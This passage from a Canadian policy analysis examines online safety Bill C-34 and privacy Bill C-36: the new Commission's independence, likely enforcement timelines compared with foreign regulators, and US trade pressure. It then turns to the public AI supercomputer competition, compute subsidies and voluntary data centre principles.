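- Section 18 makes the Commission consider expression when it writes regulations, guidelines and codes. The section does not mention compliance orders or penalties, where a mistake could do the most immediate damage. The Charter partly fills this gap, because the Supreme Court requires regulators to weigh Charter values in individual decisions too.
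- Section 32(3) would help a social media company that wanted to defend its users' expression, but one that found it cheaper to delete their posts could ignore it.

Publishing draft rules is probably more useful than any of these. Civil liberties groups could object to a bad rule before it took effect, and a court could later look at how the Commission responded. Geist accepts that the consultation and publication requirements are "genuine constraints", though he considers the safeguards largely procedural.

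The best reply to the censorship argument comes from MediaPolicy.ca, which says platforms could stop recommending hate speech instead of removing it. An author loses less when a post reaches fewer people than when it is deleted, especially if the platform had been promoting it to people who never asked for it. But the author may not know that the platform has stopped recommending the post, and would find it hard to challenge an unannounced decision.

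### Amendments on independence

OpenMedia asked the heritage committee for three changes to the Commission's structure:

- **A full quorum before it can act.** This would end the chairperson's power to make rules and impose penalties alone. It could also slow the Commission's start if cabinet took a long time to find members. Letting the chairperson hire staff and begin consultations, but nothing more, would avoid most of the delay.
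- **Vetting of nominees by MPs from all parties.** Candidates would have to answer questions about their experience and their ties to the government or the industry. Unless the committee could also reject them, a majority government would still get its choice, but a weak or partisan nominee would be more embarrassing to appoint.
- **Parliamentary review of the most important regulations.** A committee would examine them through the Commission's annual reports. MPs could then question a rule on its merits, although the review would come after companies had started to follow it. Britain's procedure, which gives Parliament a chance to reject a code before it takes effect, would be stronger and slower.

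None of the three would stop cabinet from demoting a chairperson or give the Commission control of its own funding. Parliament could prevent demotions by giving the chairperson a fixed term in that role and allowing removal only for cause. It could address funding by letting the Commission set its own fees with the Treasury Board's approval, as the CRTC does.

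## How long until the Commission could fine anyone

The day after Miller introduced Bill C-34, Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne asked the government how long the country would have to wait for the bill's protections against pornography, according to the Senate of Canada's *Protecting Youth from Exposure to Online Pornography* (2026). Almost none of the remaining steps has a deadline, so nobody can give an exact answer. Judging by the bills' progress and how long similar regulators took, the Commission could probably fine a small company in 2029 for failing its users. A large fine against a company like Meta would probably come in 2030 or later.

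### Where the bills stand

MPs debated Bill C-34 at second reading on three days in October. Geist quotes several of them from the 29 October sitting, recorded in the House of Commons of Canada's *Debates (Hansard) No. 158* (2026). By 5 November the bill was before the heritage committee, which had approved at least 16 hours of hearings. The committee has nearly finished them and will turn to amendments in the new year.

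In its June report on children and social media, the committee had already recommended an independent regulator with monetary penalties, a legally enforceable duty of care, and rules that cover chatbots (Geist 2026, *The Wrong Ban*). It did not recommend banning social media for children, so its members may be more willing to change the age limit than the Commission's powers.

Bill C-36 is much further behind. In late July it was waiting for second reading and had not been debated, according to the official record of the bill, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). The House of Commons of Canada's *Votes* (2026) lists no recorded vote on it up to 8 October, and the bill appears to be still waiting in December.

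The government has the votes to pass both bills, but few to spare. In June it won several votes by margins such as 166 to 159. It has also been willing to cut debate short, and between 4 May and 15 June the Commons approved time allocation, which limits how long MPs can debate a bill, for eight government bills. Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* (2026) reports that the government also shut down debate on C-22, a bill on police access to digital information, despite the opposition's privacy objections.

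It could do the same for C-34 and C-36. The slow progress of C-36 therefore reflects the government's priorities more than the opposition's ability to block it.

### The remaining steps

The table shows what must happen before the Commission can penalise a company under Bill C-34. Bill C-36 has to go through the same stages in Parliament, starting with second reading, and then wait for C-34 to come into force.

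| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Consider amendments | Heritage committee | None |
| Report stage and third reading | House of Commons | None, though the government can limit debate |
| Three readings and committee study | Senate | None |
| Agree on any Senate amendments | Both houses | None |
| Royal assent | Governor General | None, but it usually follows within days |
| Bring the act into force | Cabinet | None of practical use |
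| Appoint members and hire staff | Cabinet, then the Commission | None |
| Set user thresholds or designate services | Cabinet | None |
| Draft, consult on and adopt detailed rules | The Commission | None, but people must have a reasonable chance to comment |
| Investigate and issue a notice of violation | The Commission | Three years after it learns of the conduct |

The only outside limit on how long cabinet could wait to bring the act into force is the Statutes Repeal Act. This general federal law repeals provisions that cabinet has not brought into force after about ten years, unless Parliament or cabinet acts to keep them.

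#### Time in Parliament

Bill C-9, a recent hate crime bill, is a useful guide to timing because it raised some of the same arguments about speech. The government introduced it in September 2025, and the Commons passed it on 25 March 2026. The Senate then amended it, and the Commons voted on the amendments on 17 June, twelve weeks after first passing the bill.

If the Commons passes C-34 in March or April and the Senate takes about as long, royal assent could come in June or July 2027. A longer committee stage would probably delay it until the fall. The Senate might ask for changes, but the bill has at least one motivated supporter there, Senator Miville-Dechêne, who said she was pleased that the government had listened on protecting children.

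Late 2027 is about the earliest C-36 could become law, and 2028 is more likely. Its predecessor, Bill C-27, died two and a half years after it was introduced, while a Commons committee was still studying it. The government has a majority this time, but C-36 is a long bill and its choice of regulator is contentious.

#### Setting up the Commission

Geist quotes Conservative MP Jacob Mantle, who told the House that the government expects the Commission to need "between 12 and 18 months, or more" before it can make regulations, issue orders or give guidance. If that period starts at royal assent in mid-2027, the Commission would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2028. Officials' estimates for new institutions tend to be optimistic, and this one depends on cabinet finding members quickly.

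Some of the work can overlap. Officials can draft the user thresholds while the Senate studies the bill, and cabinet can choose a chairperson before the act takes effect. The Commission would not need all of its detailed rules to open a case, because the 24-hour removal rule and the crisis rule for chatbots are in the act itself. It could enforce both once cabinet has brought those sections into force and set the thresholds.

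The Commission could act even earlier against a company that refused to give its user numbers, since that duty applies before any thresholds exist. Regulators in other countries have often issued their first fines for such refusals. A fine of this kind would show that the Commission was working but would be little evidence that it could make a product safer.

The age limit could start before the Commission is ready. The Commission could still open a case in 2029 against a platform that ignored the limit in 2028, but the platform would have a good defence if nobody had told it which age checks were acceptable. Conservative MP Tamara Kronis pointed out that the bill sets no expiry date for restrictions that the government describes as temporary.

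### Money and staff

Budget 2026 puts the cost of the online safety regulator at $176 million over five years, as Collins reported on 5 November. That averages about $35 million a year, though a new body normally spends less until it has hired its staff.

In 2024, the Parliamentary Budget Officer, Parliament's independent financial analyst, estimated that the regulator and ombudsperson proposed in Bill C-63 would cost $201 million over five years, assuming about 330 employees at full strength. That estimate is the best guide to what the new budget, which is about 12% lower, could buy. Bill C-34 saves some money by dropping the ombudsperson, but it adds chatbots, the age limit and age checks for pornography to the regulator's work.

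Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2023 that Ofcom, the country's online safety regulator, expected to have spent £169 million (about $300 million) on online safety by spring 2025. Ofcom had not fined anyone under the new law by then. Canada has 41 million people to Britain's 69 million, but that does not make it much cheaper to regulate the same platforms. An investigation of TikTok's recommendation system, for example, needs engineers and lawyers in either country.

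If the $176 million must also pay for privacy enforcement under C-36, the Commission will be short of money. The Privacy Commissioner's office already spends more than $30 million a year overseeing government and business, and it doesn't have to defend large penalties in court.

Taxpayers will cover the Commission's costs until cabinet makes regulations to charge regulated services. Britain charges companies with at least £250 million in relevant worldwide revenue, with some exceptions. The European Union charges the largest platforms a yearly fee, but Meta and TikTok challenged how the European Commission calculated it, and the EU's General Court ruled for them in September 2025. The court objected mainly to the legal form used, and gave the European Commission up to a year to correct the mistake. The same companies will probably examine Canada's fee regulations as closely.

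### How long other regulators took

The table compares three online safety laws with two other laws that are useful for judging Canada. One, Canada's anti-spam law, let the CRTC impose penalties of up to $10 million on businesses. The other, a California privacy law that voters approved in 2020, created the California Privacy Protection Agency to enforce privacy rules.

| Law | Became law | Main duties began | First significant fine | Time from law to fine | Was it paid? |
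|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | October 2023 | January to July 2025, in stages | £1 million against AVS Group, December 2025 | About 2 years | Unclear |
| EU Digital Services Act | October 2022 | August 2023 for the largest platforms | €120 million against X, December 2025 | About 3 years | Unclear, and X went to court |
| Australia's under-16 rule | December 2024 | December 2025 | None by March 2026 | More than 15 months | Does not apply |
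| Canada's anti-spam law | December 2010 | July 2014 | $1.1 million against Compu-Finder, March 2015 | More than 4 years | Reduced to $200,000 in 2017 |
| California's privacy law | November 2020 | January 2023 | US$632,500 against Honda, March 2025 | More than 4 years | Honda agreed to pay |

#### Britain

Ofcom was the fastest, but it had existed since 2003, and the government chose it for the job in 2020, which gave it three years to hire staff and study the industry before the Online Safety Act passed. It still took until December 2024 to publish its first codes on illegal content, and platforms had to comply from March 2025. The duties to protect children followed in July.

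Ofcom's first fine came in October 2025, when it ordered the message board 4chan to pay £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. Two months later, Ofcom imposed its first £1 million fine on AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites without effective age checks.

Both companies are far smaller than Meta. Small pornography sites make sensible first targets, because an investigator can see from the site itself whether it checks ages. It takes much longer to show that a large platform with thousands of moderators and a long safety plan has inadequate measures. The Commission will probably also begin with simple cases, and its first fines may be far below the billions that Solomon described.

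#### The European Union

The case against X shows that fining a large platform can take two years. The European Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023, less than four months after the first duties took effect, published its preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed the fine in December 2025. The violations concerned X's paid blue check marks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, and such violations are easier to prove than harm from its content. X challenged the decision before the General Court in February 2026.

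The European Commission also had thousands of employees and decades of experience investigating large companies when it began. Canada's Commission would start with neither, although its narrower process should be quicker.

#### Australia

Australia's under-16 rule gave platforms a year to prepare. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, had existed since 2015. In March 2026, more than three months after the rule took effect, the Commissioner raised concerns about whether five large platforms were complying and said it was investigating. It has to ask the Federal Court to impose the highest penalties, which can reach A$49.5 million.

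A legal dispute can continue long after a regulator issues a fine. In October 2023, Australia's eSafety Commissioner fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about child sexual abuse material. X did not pay. It argued that it did not have to answer, and an appeal court rejected that argument only in July 2025. A company facing a $1 billion penalty would have far more reason to fight than X did.

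#### Canada and California

These two examples are less encouraging, and they have more in common with the Commission's situation than the British case does.

Canada's anti-spam law had an experienced regulator, the CRTC, but officials spent years on regulations and businesses lobbied hard over them. The main rules took effect three and a half years after royal assent. The CRTC then took only eight months to announce a $1.1 million penalty against Compu-Finder. The company contested the penalty, and the CRTC cut it to $200,000. Compu-Finder then argued that the law was unconstitutional and lost. The case ended in 2021, when the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear it.

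California had to build its privacy agency from nothing, as Canada would have to build the Commission. It appointed the agency's first board within five months of the vote, but the agency could not begin enforcing the new law until July 2023. The agency issued some small fines to data brokers that had not registered, but its first significant fine came more than four years after the vote. Much of the delay came from writing regulations, which Bill C-34 would also leave to the Commission.

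### A realistic estimate

If C-34 gets royal assent in mid-2027, the first significant fine would come in the second half of 2029 at Britain's pace, the second half of 2030 at the EU's pace, and the second half of 2031 at the pace of the anti-spam law.

The government's estimate leads to a similar date. A Commission ready by the end of 2028 could finish a simple case within six to twelve months, so its first fine over harm to users would come in 2029. A case against a large platform could easily take two years, which would put the fine in late 2030 or 2031, not counting any court challenge. Cabinet could shorten the wait by appointing members immediately and setting the thresholds as soon as the act passes, but it can do little to speed up a fair investigation.

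Canada's next fixed election date is in October 2029, around when the Commission might issue its first penalties. If the Conservatives won, they could change the act or replace cabinet's regulations before the Commission had finished a major case.

#### Geist's forecast for privacy

Three days after Solomon introduced Bill C-36, Geist (2026) wrote that the government was updating privacy law "for 2030 or later", not for 2027. He blamed the delay on the decision to give enforcement to a new regulator that would take years to establish.

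The date looks about right. If C-36 becomes law in early 2028, businesses will expect time to prepare. Quebec gave them two years before its new privacy penalties took effect, as did the EU with its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. A similar wait in Canada would mean enforcement from early 2030 and a first significant penalty later that year or in 2031. Gowling WLG (2026), which advises businesses on the bill, also warns that the bill's duties "may take years" to apply after royal assent.

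Setting up a new regulator probably adds only a year or two to the delay, because a two-year wait would have been normal even with the Privacy Commissioner in charge.

The government could reduce that delay by letting the Privacy Commissioner issue orders and penalties until the Commission was ready. That would require an amendment, and if the temporary arrangement worked well, the later transfer to the Commission would be harder to justify.

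### Pressure from the United States

Most of the companies that could face the largest fines are American, and Canada sends most of its exports to the United States. The Canadian government therefore has a strong reason to consider Washington's reaction before bringing the act into force or setting the thresholds.

#### The digital services tax

A law can fail even after Parliament has passed it, as Canada's digital services tax did. The tax took effect in June 2024 and charged large technology companies 3% of certain revenue from Canadian users. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025 and covered revenue back to 2022. On 27 June, President Donald Trump ended trade talks with Canada over the tax. Two days later, the government announced that it would repeal the tax, and talks resumed.

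The tax was a more obvious target than C-34. Washington could calculate what American companies would owe, and the payment was due within days. A fine under C-34 depends on a company breaking the law, and nobody will know the amount for years. But within days of a threat, the Canadian government gave up a tax it had defended for years, so other countries and companies have reason to think that pressure works.

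#### The trade agreement

The Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA) required the three countries to begin a joint review on 1 July 2026. They can extend the agreement for another 16 years if all three consent. Otherwise they review it every year, and it expires in 2036 unless they later agree to an extension. Yearly reviews would give Washington a regular chance to demand changes to Canada's digital laws, including while cabinet is writing the regulations for C-34.

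American officials were already making such demands. In December 2025, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that Canada's laws on online streaming and online news were among the problems to settle in the review. C-34 could easily join that list.

Companies could also base a legal argument on Article 19.17 of the agreement, which limits a government's ability to hold a platform liable for users' posts as though the platform had created them. Canada could reply that C-34 penalises a platform for its own inadequate measures, and that the agreement makes an exception for protecting children from sexual exploitation. Canada's case would be strongest for the two sexual categories of content and weakest for hatred, where the exception helps less.

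The United States would find it awkward to object to some parts of C-34 because it has similar laws. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove sexual images shared without consent. Canada's limit is stricter, at 24 hours. Several American states have also restricted children's use of social media.

#### The streaming decision

In a more recent example, Miller said on 3 June 2026, a week before introducing C-34, that the government would direct the CRTC to review a two-week-old decision requiring streaming services to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more. Geist calls this a major reversal of a policy that had taken years to develop. Two days earlier, the Commons had voted 193 to 134 against a Conservative motion to eliminate what the party calls the "streaming tax".

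American officials had long complained about the streaming law, but it also had many critics in Canada, so foreign pressure may not have been the main reason. The episode shows how quickly the government can change course on a technology regulator's decision. Cabinet could not send the new Commission's decisions back in the same way, so anyone worried about a particular outcome has good reason to lobby before the Commission exists.

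#### The G20 and retaliation over fines

The United States chairs the G20 this year and has made cutting regulation one of its priorities. Solomon still raised AI safety with other G20 countries in September, consistent with his argument in Montréal that Canada should write its own rules. G20 statements do not bind Canada, so pressure at the G20 matters less to these bills than the threat of tariffs.

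Europe's experience suggests that Washington would respond to individual fines as well as to new laws. After the European Commission fined X, the US government threatened to restrict European service companies. It also barred five Europeans from entering the country over what it called censorship of Americans. One of them was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. Members of Canada's Commission would have to consider that they might be barred too.

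This pressure did not stop the European Commission from fining X, and Ofcom has continued to fine American-owned companies. Canada depends more on American trade than the EU or Britain does, so it may be more cautious, particularly about a penalty in the billions.

### Lobbying by companies

Companies can weaken the bills without help from a foreign government. Gowling WLG told businesses to treat the summer as a key time to identify problems with C-36 and prepare submissions. Such lobbying can improve a law, because companies often know which rules will not work in practice, but it can also produce exceptions that few people notice.

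The largest companies may not ask for weaker rules, because they can afford age checks, long safety plans and staff lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. In September, Collins interviewed competition advocate Keldon Bester about why Ottawa should protect smaller players when it implements C-34. Cabinet's choice of user thresholds could matter most to small chatbot companies, for which the bill makes little allowance.

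The government also faces pressure to strengthen C-34, and *‘Waiting too long’* (Griffin, 2026) reported in October that young people were among those asking for this. MPs would find it hard to vote against protecting children while those campaigners and bereaved parents were watching, so most of the important lobbying may come after the bill passes, when officials set thresholds and technical rules that attract less attention.

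Companies can also threaten to withdraw a service. Meta has avoided paying publishers under Canada's Online News Act by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in the country since August 2023, though the government did not repeal the law. A chatbot company could withhold a new product from Canada while cabinet decides which services to regulate.

Even a fixed starting date does not guarantee that a provision will take effect. Canada's anti-spam law would have let people sue spammers from 1 July 2017. Businesses warned of many class actions, and cabinet suspended the provision that June. It has still not taken effect.

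## The public AI supercomputer and the rules for data centres

Solomon's other promise in Montréal, to reveal "early this fall" who would build a public AI supercomputer, had a much shorter deadline, and he missed it. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that on 30 October he said the choice would come "early in the new year", but gives no reason for the delay. Slides from the *SCIP Call for Applications* (ISED, 2026) show that in May the federal industry department, ISED, had told applicants to expect an answer in the fall.

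The government does not appear to have named a builder since. In late November, ISED's *Government of Canada to make announcement on AI compute* (2026) preceded an announcement about a separate subsidy for companies.

### How the competition works

The industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), is choosing the supercomputer's builder through its AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP). The money dates from the April 2024 budget, which set aside $700 million (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada needs a builder for one of the world’s most powerful supercomputers*), and the November 2025 budget raised that to $925.6 million. The builder can get up to about $890 million over seven fiscal years, starting in 2026–27, to design, build and run the system. Parliament and the Treasury Board still have to authorise the spending.

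Applications opened on 15 April and closed on 1 June, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). Only Canadian non-profits, universities and colleges could lead a bid, though companies could join as partners. ISED wants one lead organization responsible for the whole system, but the machines can be in more than one place.

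Under ISED's *Program guide*, the department first screens out bidders that are ineligible or cannot show Canadian control. It then scores the remaining bids, with technical execution counting for 60% and the government's priorities for 40%. Those priorities are computing capacity, speed, room to expand, sovereignty and economic benefit.

The guide marks 13 of the 21 technical categories as common to both parts, including whether suppliers have committed to deliver the chips and whether the building already has power and cooling. A bidder with a nearly finished building therefore has an advantage over one with an undeveloped site but a better plan for supporting research. The guide does not give the weight of each category, so nobody outside the department can tell how large that advantage is.

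The intended users are academic researchers and companies doing research and development. The builder must reserve some capacity for industry, though the guide does not set how much, and can charge companies for private work. A second organization, which ISED will select separately, would run the help desk, train users and allocate computing time, so the choice of builder will not settle who gets to use the machine.

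### How large it would be

ISED has not set a required number of GPUs, the main chips used to train and run AI models, because their prices are changing too quickly. ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program FAQ* also gives no minimum or maximum project size, and ISED asks only for a system "of national significance".

Canada is starting well behind. Hemmadi reports that in November 2025 Canada had none of the world's 50 most powerful supercomputers, and that Simon Fraser University's Fir, built with $80 million in public money, ranked 78th. Britain spent £225 million (about $400 million) on Isambard-AI, which ranked 11th when it launched in July 2025. Canada has more than twice as much to spend, but the money must also cover years of operation, and chips have become more expensive.

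As a rough estimate, the $890 million would buy about 8,500 GPUs if two-thirds of it went to hardware, at $70,000 for each GPU and its share of the networking, storage and other equipment. The US Department of Energy plans to put 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips into Solstice, a research supercomputer. The Canadian system could still help university researchers a great deal, but it would not match the largest American projects.

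The builder should offer significant service about 18 months after signing a funding agreement. If Solomon names the winner in January 2027 and the two sides sign in March, that service would be due around September 2028. The seven years of funding end in March 2033, so a later start leaves less time to run the system on federal money unless Ottawa extends the program. A delay could also raise the cost, because the bidders based their June applications on suppliers' prices at the time.

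### The known bidders

ISED does not release applicants' names. The best-known bid comes from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, and Simon Fraser University in British Columbia. The Queen's Journal's *Queen's, Simon Fraser University partner on bid for national supercomputing system* describes a plan for one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers at Queen's and a top-25 system at Simon Fraser. Researchers could test a project on the smaller machine before moving it to the larger one. Those rankings are goals, and other countries will also have built new machines by 2028.

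Bell Canada would design, finance, build and maintain the Kingston building, according to *Queen's signs MOU with Université de Sherbrooke to advance national supercomputing system* in The Queen's Journal. Simon Fraser would contribute its experience running large systems. The Université de Sherbrooke joined in June and brings experience with small, distributed data centres.

Less is known about competing bids. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a federally funded non-profit that pools universities' computing power, led a joint response when ISED asked for ideas in 2025, but that does not show it submitted a formal bid in 2026. In Research Money's *Canada ready to build its own world-class supercomputer*, Ryan Grant, a leader of the Queen's project, predicted a bid from Quebec, probably from Laval University. He also expected Simon Fraser to submit its own proposal, but it joined Queen's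 instead, so his prediction is weak evidence of a Laval bid.

### Programs that are easy to confuse with it

Ottawa has several other plans for AI computing and calls most of them "sovereign" too. Only the first row of this table describes the supercomputer that Solomon promised.

| Program | What it does | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program | Pays for a public supercomputer | Up to about $890 million | No builder named |
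| AI Compute Access Fund | Pays part of smaller companies' computing bills | $1 billion | $118 million committed |
| Budget 2026 pledge | Would help Canadian AI companies secure space in private data centres | 500 megawatts | Details unsettled |
| European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking | Lets Canadians apply to use European supercomputers | 14 supercomputers | Canada has joined |

The government is also working with TELUS on large private data centres, and announced progress on that project in May (Government of Canada, 2026).

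#### The AI Compute Access Fund

The Logic reported that the government created the fund with $300 million to help companies with their bills until new infrastructure was ready. The June AI strategy added $700 million, the figure Solomon used in Montréal, making the fund larger than the supercomputer budget.

On 26 November Solomon announced the fund's next phase and a larger subsidy for using Canadian providers. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the fund covers up to 50% of a company's eligible cloud computing costs, or up to 80% if the provider is Canadian-owned, up from 67%. Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees, be developing AI products or services, and have computing costs of between $100,000 and $5 million. The new call for proposals is for health and life sciences projects. So far the fund has committed an average of about $1.3 million each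 to 89 companies.

The higher rate is a strong incentive to buy Canadian, but it could be expensive for taxpayers. Suppose a startup can buy the computing it needs from an American company for $1 million. With the full subsidy, it pays $500,000. If a Canadian provider charges $2 million for the same service, the startup pays only $400,000, while taxpayers pay $1.6 million. A Canadian provider could charge up to two and a half times the American price before the American service became cheaper for the startup. ISED can prevent this by checking whether prices are reasonable before it accepts a cost as eligible.

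#### The 500-megawatt pledge

A subsidy does not help a startup that cannot find any computing capacity to buy. In Scott (2026), *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, Ali Asaria of the startup Transformer Lab says "almost nobody has capacity available at any price." Data centre builders need large advance commitments from customers to get loans, and they prefer a rich foreign company's commitment to one from a startup that might fail.

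In Budget 2026, published on 5 November, the government promises to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of capacity. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026) describes the plan as financial backing, so the government would not build the data centres itself. It could use offtake agreements, which are promises to buy future capacity, and backstops, which cover some of the loss if a customer cannot pay. A group of startups could then look as reliable to a bank as one large customer.

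Megawatts measure how much electricity a data centre can use, so the figure does not show how many chips Canadian companies would get or how good those chips would be. Canada now has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity, according to a Boston Consulting Group report that Scott cites, but Bell alone plans a 1,200-megawatt site in Saskatchewan. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, told Scott that 500 megawatts would be a lot today but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

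The guarantees may cost taxpayers little if demand keeps growing. But if demand collapses, many startups could default at once and leave the government paying for unused capacity. The government has not yet explained how it would limit that risk.

#### The European program

On the day Solomon gave his new date for the supercomputer, Canada joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a network that includes ten quantum computers and 19 "AI factories". The Logic had reported in December 2025 that Canada was considering the European Union's offer to join.

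Canadian researchers and businesses can apply to use JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, which could help them well before a Canadian machine is ready. However, membership does not guarantee anyone a particular amount of computing time. Solomon told McLauchlan that the Canadian supercomputer could eventually join the network.

### What "sovereign" computing would secure

ISED defines sovereign computing as a system located in Canada and under Canadian governance, with control over data and operations remaining in the country. The purpose is to prevent a foreign company or government from cutting off Canadian users, deciding what they can work on or getting hold of their data.

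Nancy Ross, vice-principal of research at Queen's, told The Queen's Journal that researchers now buy time on foreign clouds, which she called very expensive and "not secure". Her security complaint is too broad, since large cloud companies often have better defences against hackers than universities do. The better argument is that a Canadian hospital cannot control which country's courts have power over its cloud provider.

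#### American law

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities use a warrant or other legal order to obtain data from a company under US jurisdiction, even if the data is stored abroad. The Act therefore also covers data held in an Amazon or Microsoft data centre in Toronto. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's approval.

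Encryption helps if the customer keeps the key, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to train a model on it. Canadian ownership gives better but incomplete protection, because a Canadian company that does a lot of business in the United States could also receive an American order.

The program guide requires safeguards against "extraterritorial restriction", but is inconsistent about how strong they must be. One passage calls for safeguards that "limit instances" in which a foreign party can restrict access on its own, while another says bidders must ensure that a foreign party cannot do so. The guide also says the system "ensures" that data stays in Canada, but bidders are asked only to "prioritize" this. ISED should settle both points in the funding agreement, since that is the document it can enforce.

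#### Foreign chips

The supercomputer will almost certainly depend on foreign chips, most likely from Nvidia, an American company. Under the guide, bidders can use foreign components but should assess the risk and use Canadian technology where they can. Tenstorrent, a chip designer founded in Toronto, was lobbying Ottawa for sovereign AI contracts in November, according to The Logic. Even a chip designed in Canada would have to be made abroad, because Canada has no factory that can make the most advanced chips.

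The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and its rules can cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology. If it restricted sales to Canada, American cloud companies might have to cut off their Canadian customers immediately. A supercomputer that Canada already owned would keep running, but it would gradually fall behind without replacement parts, software updates and newer chips.

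The table compares three places where a Canadian research team might run its work.

| | Canadian public supercomputer | American company's cloud in Canada | JUPITER in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls access | Canadian institutions | The company | The European program |
| Where the data is | Canada, with possible exceptions | Canada, if the customer chooses it | Germany |
| Exposure to US data orders | Low, if the operator has little US business | High | Low |
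| Dependence on American chips | Very likely | Yes | Yes |

Data also has to travel to the computer, and about 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States, according to a Centre for International Governance Innovation estimate cited by McLauchlan. Canada and the EU plan to take the first steps toward a new direct transatlantic cable. The cable could help with work on European machines, but not with traffic between Canadian cities.

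George Ross and Feridun Hamdullahpur, who lead the Digital Research Alliance, say in *AI sovereignty depends on scale and consistency* that public computing capacity should be on Canadian soil and "reduce dependence" on foreign-owned clouds. The supercomputer could meet this realistic standard, but it could not make Canada independent of American technology, and Solomon has not claimed that it would.

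### The voluntary data centre principles

Private data centres will use far more electricity than the public supercomputer, and several large projects have met strong local opposition. On 3 September Solomon published Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles. *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports 23 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Bell and Telus.

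The companies agreed to:

- ensure that new AI infrastructure does not raise residents' electricity prices;
- minimize the amount of water it uses;
- disclose more about its local impact;
- serve a strategic purpose for Canada and create lasting local benefits.

The pledge covers data centres that the companies use as well as those they build, so, at least on paper, OpenAI could not avoid it by renting space from someone else. But "minimize" sets no limit on water use, so a company could use a great deal and still claim to have kept the promise.

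The principles are voluntary, so a company that breaks the pledge faces bad publicity but no fine. Solomon relied on this "name and shame" approach for data centres in the same speech in which he promised a regulator that could do more than that. The Commission could not step in, because neither Bill C-34 nor Bill C-36 would give it any power over electricity prices or water use.

### Why Solomon pointed to the provinces

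Solomon's remark that the provinces have "more legislative teeth" reflects how the Constitution divides power. Provinces control most electricity generation and distribution, and their regulators generally set the rates. Provinces also control most land use and permits for taking water. Ottawa has some environmental powers, particularly over fisheries, but it cannot set household electricity prices in Ontario.

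Keeping the promise on electricity prices depends partly on provincial regulators. A large data centre may need new power lines or generating stations, and households pay more if the utility spreads the cost across all its customers. A data centre company can offer to cover that cost, but the provincial regulator decides who pays.

Provinces have started to use these powers. The Logic has reported that Ontario will charge new data centres more for power and make them invest in communities, and that Alberta is bringing in rules to block frivolous proposals. In Quebec, large new electricity users need the government's permission to connect to the grid. Residents' protection will therefore depend on where they live, and provinces competing for investment may be tempted to ask less of data centres.

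Ottawa could still make its principles binding on companies that want federal money. The 500-megawatt pledge is a good place to start because the government has not yet settled the terms. A contract for a federal guarantee could require the builder to pay for its own grid connection and publish its water use, and could let Ottawa withdraw the guarantee if the builder did not comply. Ottawa already asks bidders in the supercomputer competition to estimate how many litres of water they would draw and discharge each year. These conditions would not apply to a company such as Meta that can finance a data centre without federal help, so the provinces would still have to regulate the largest projects.
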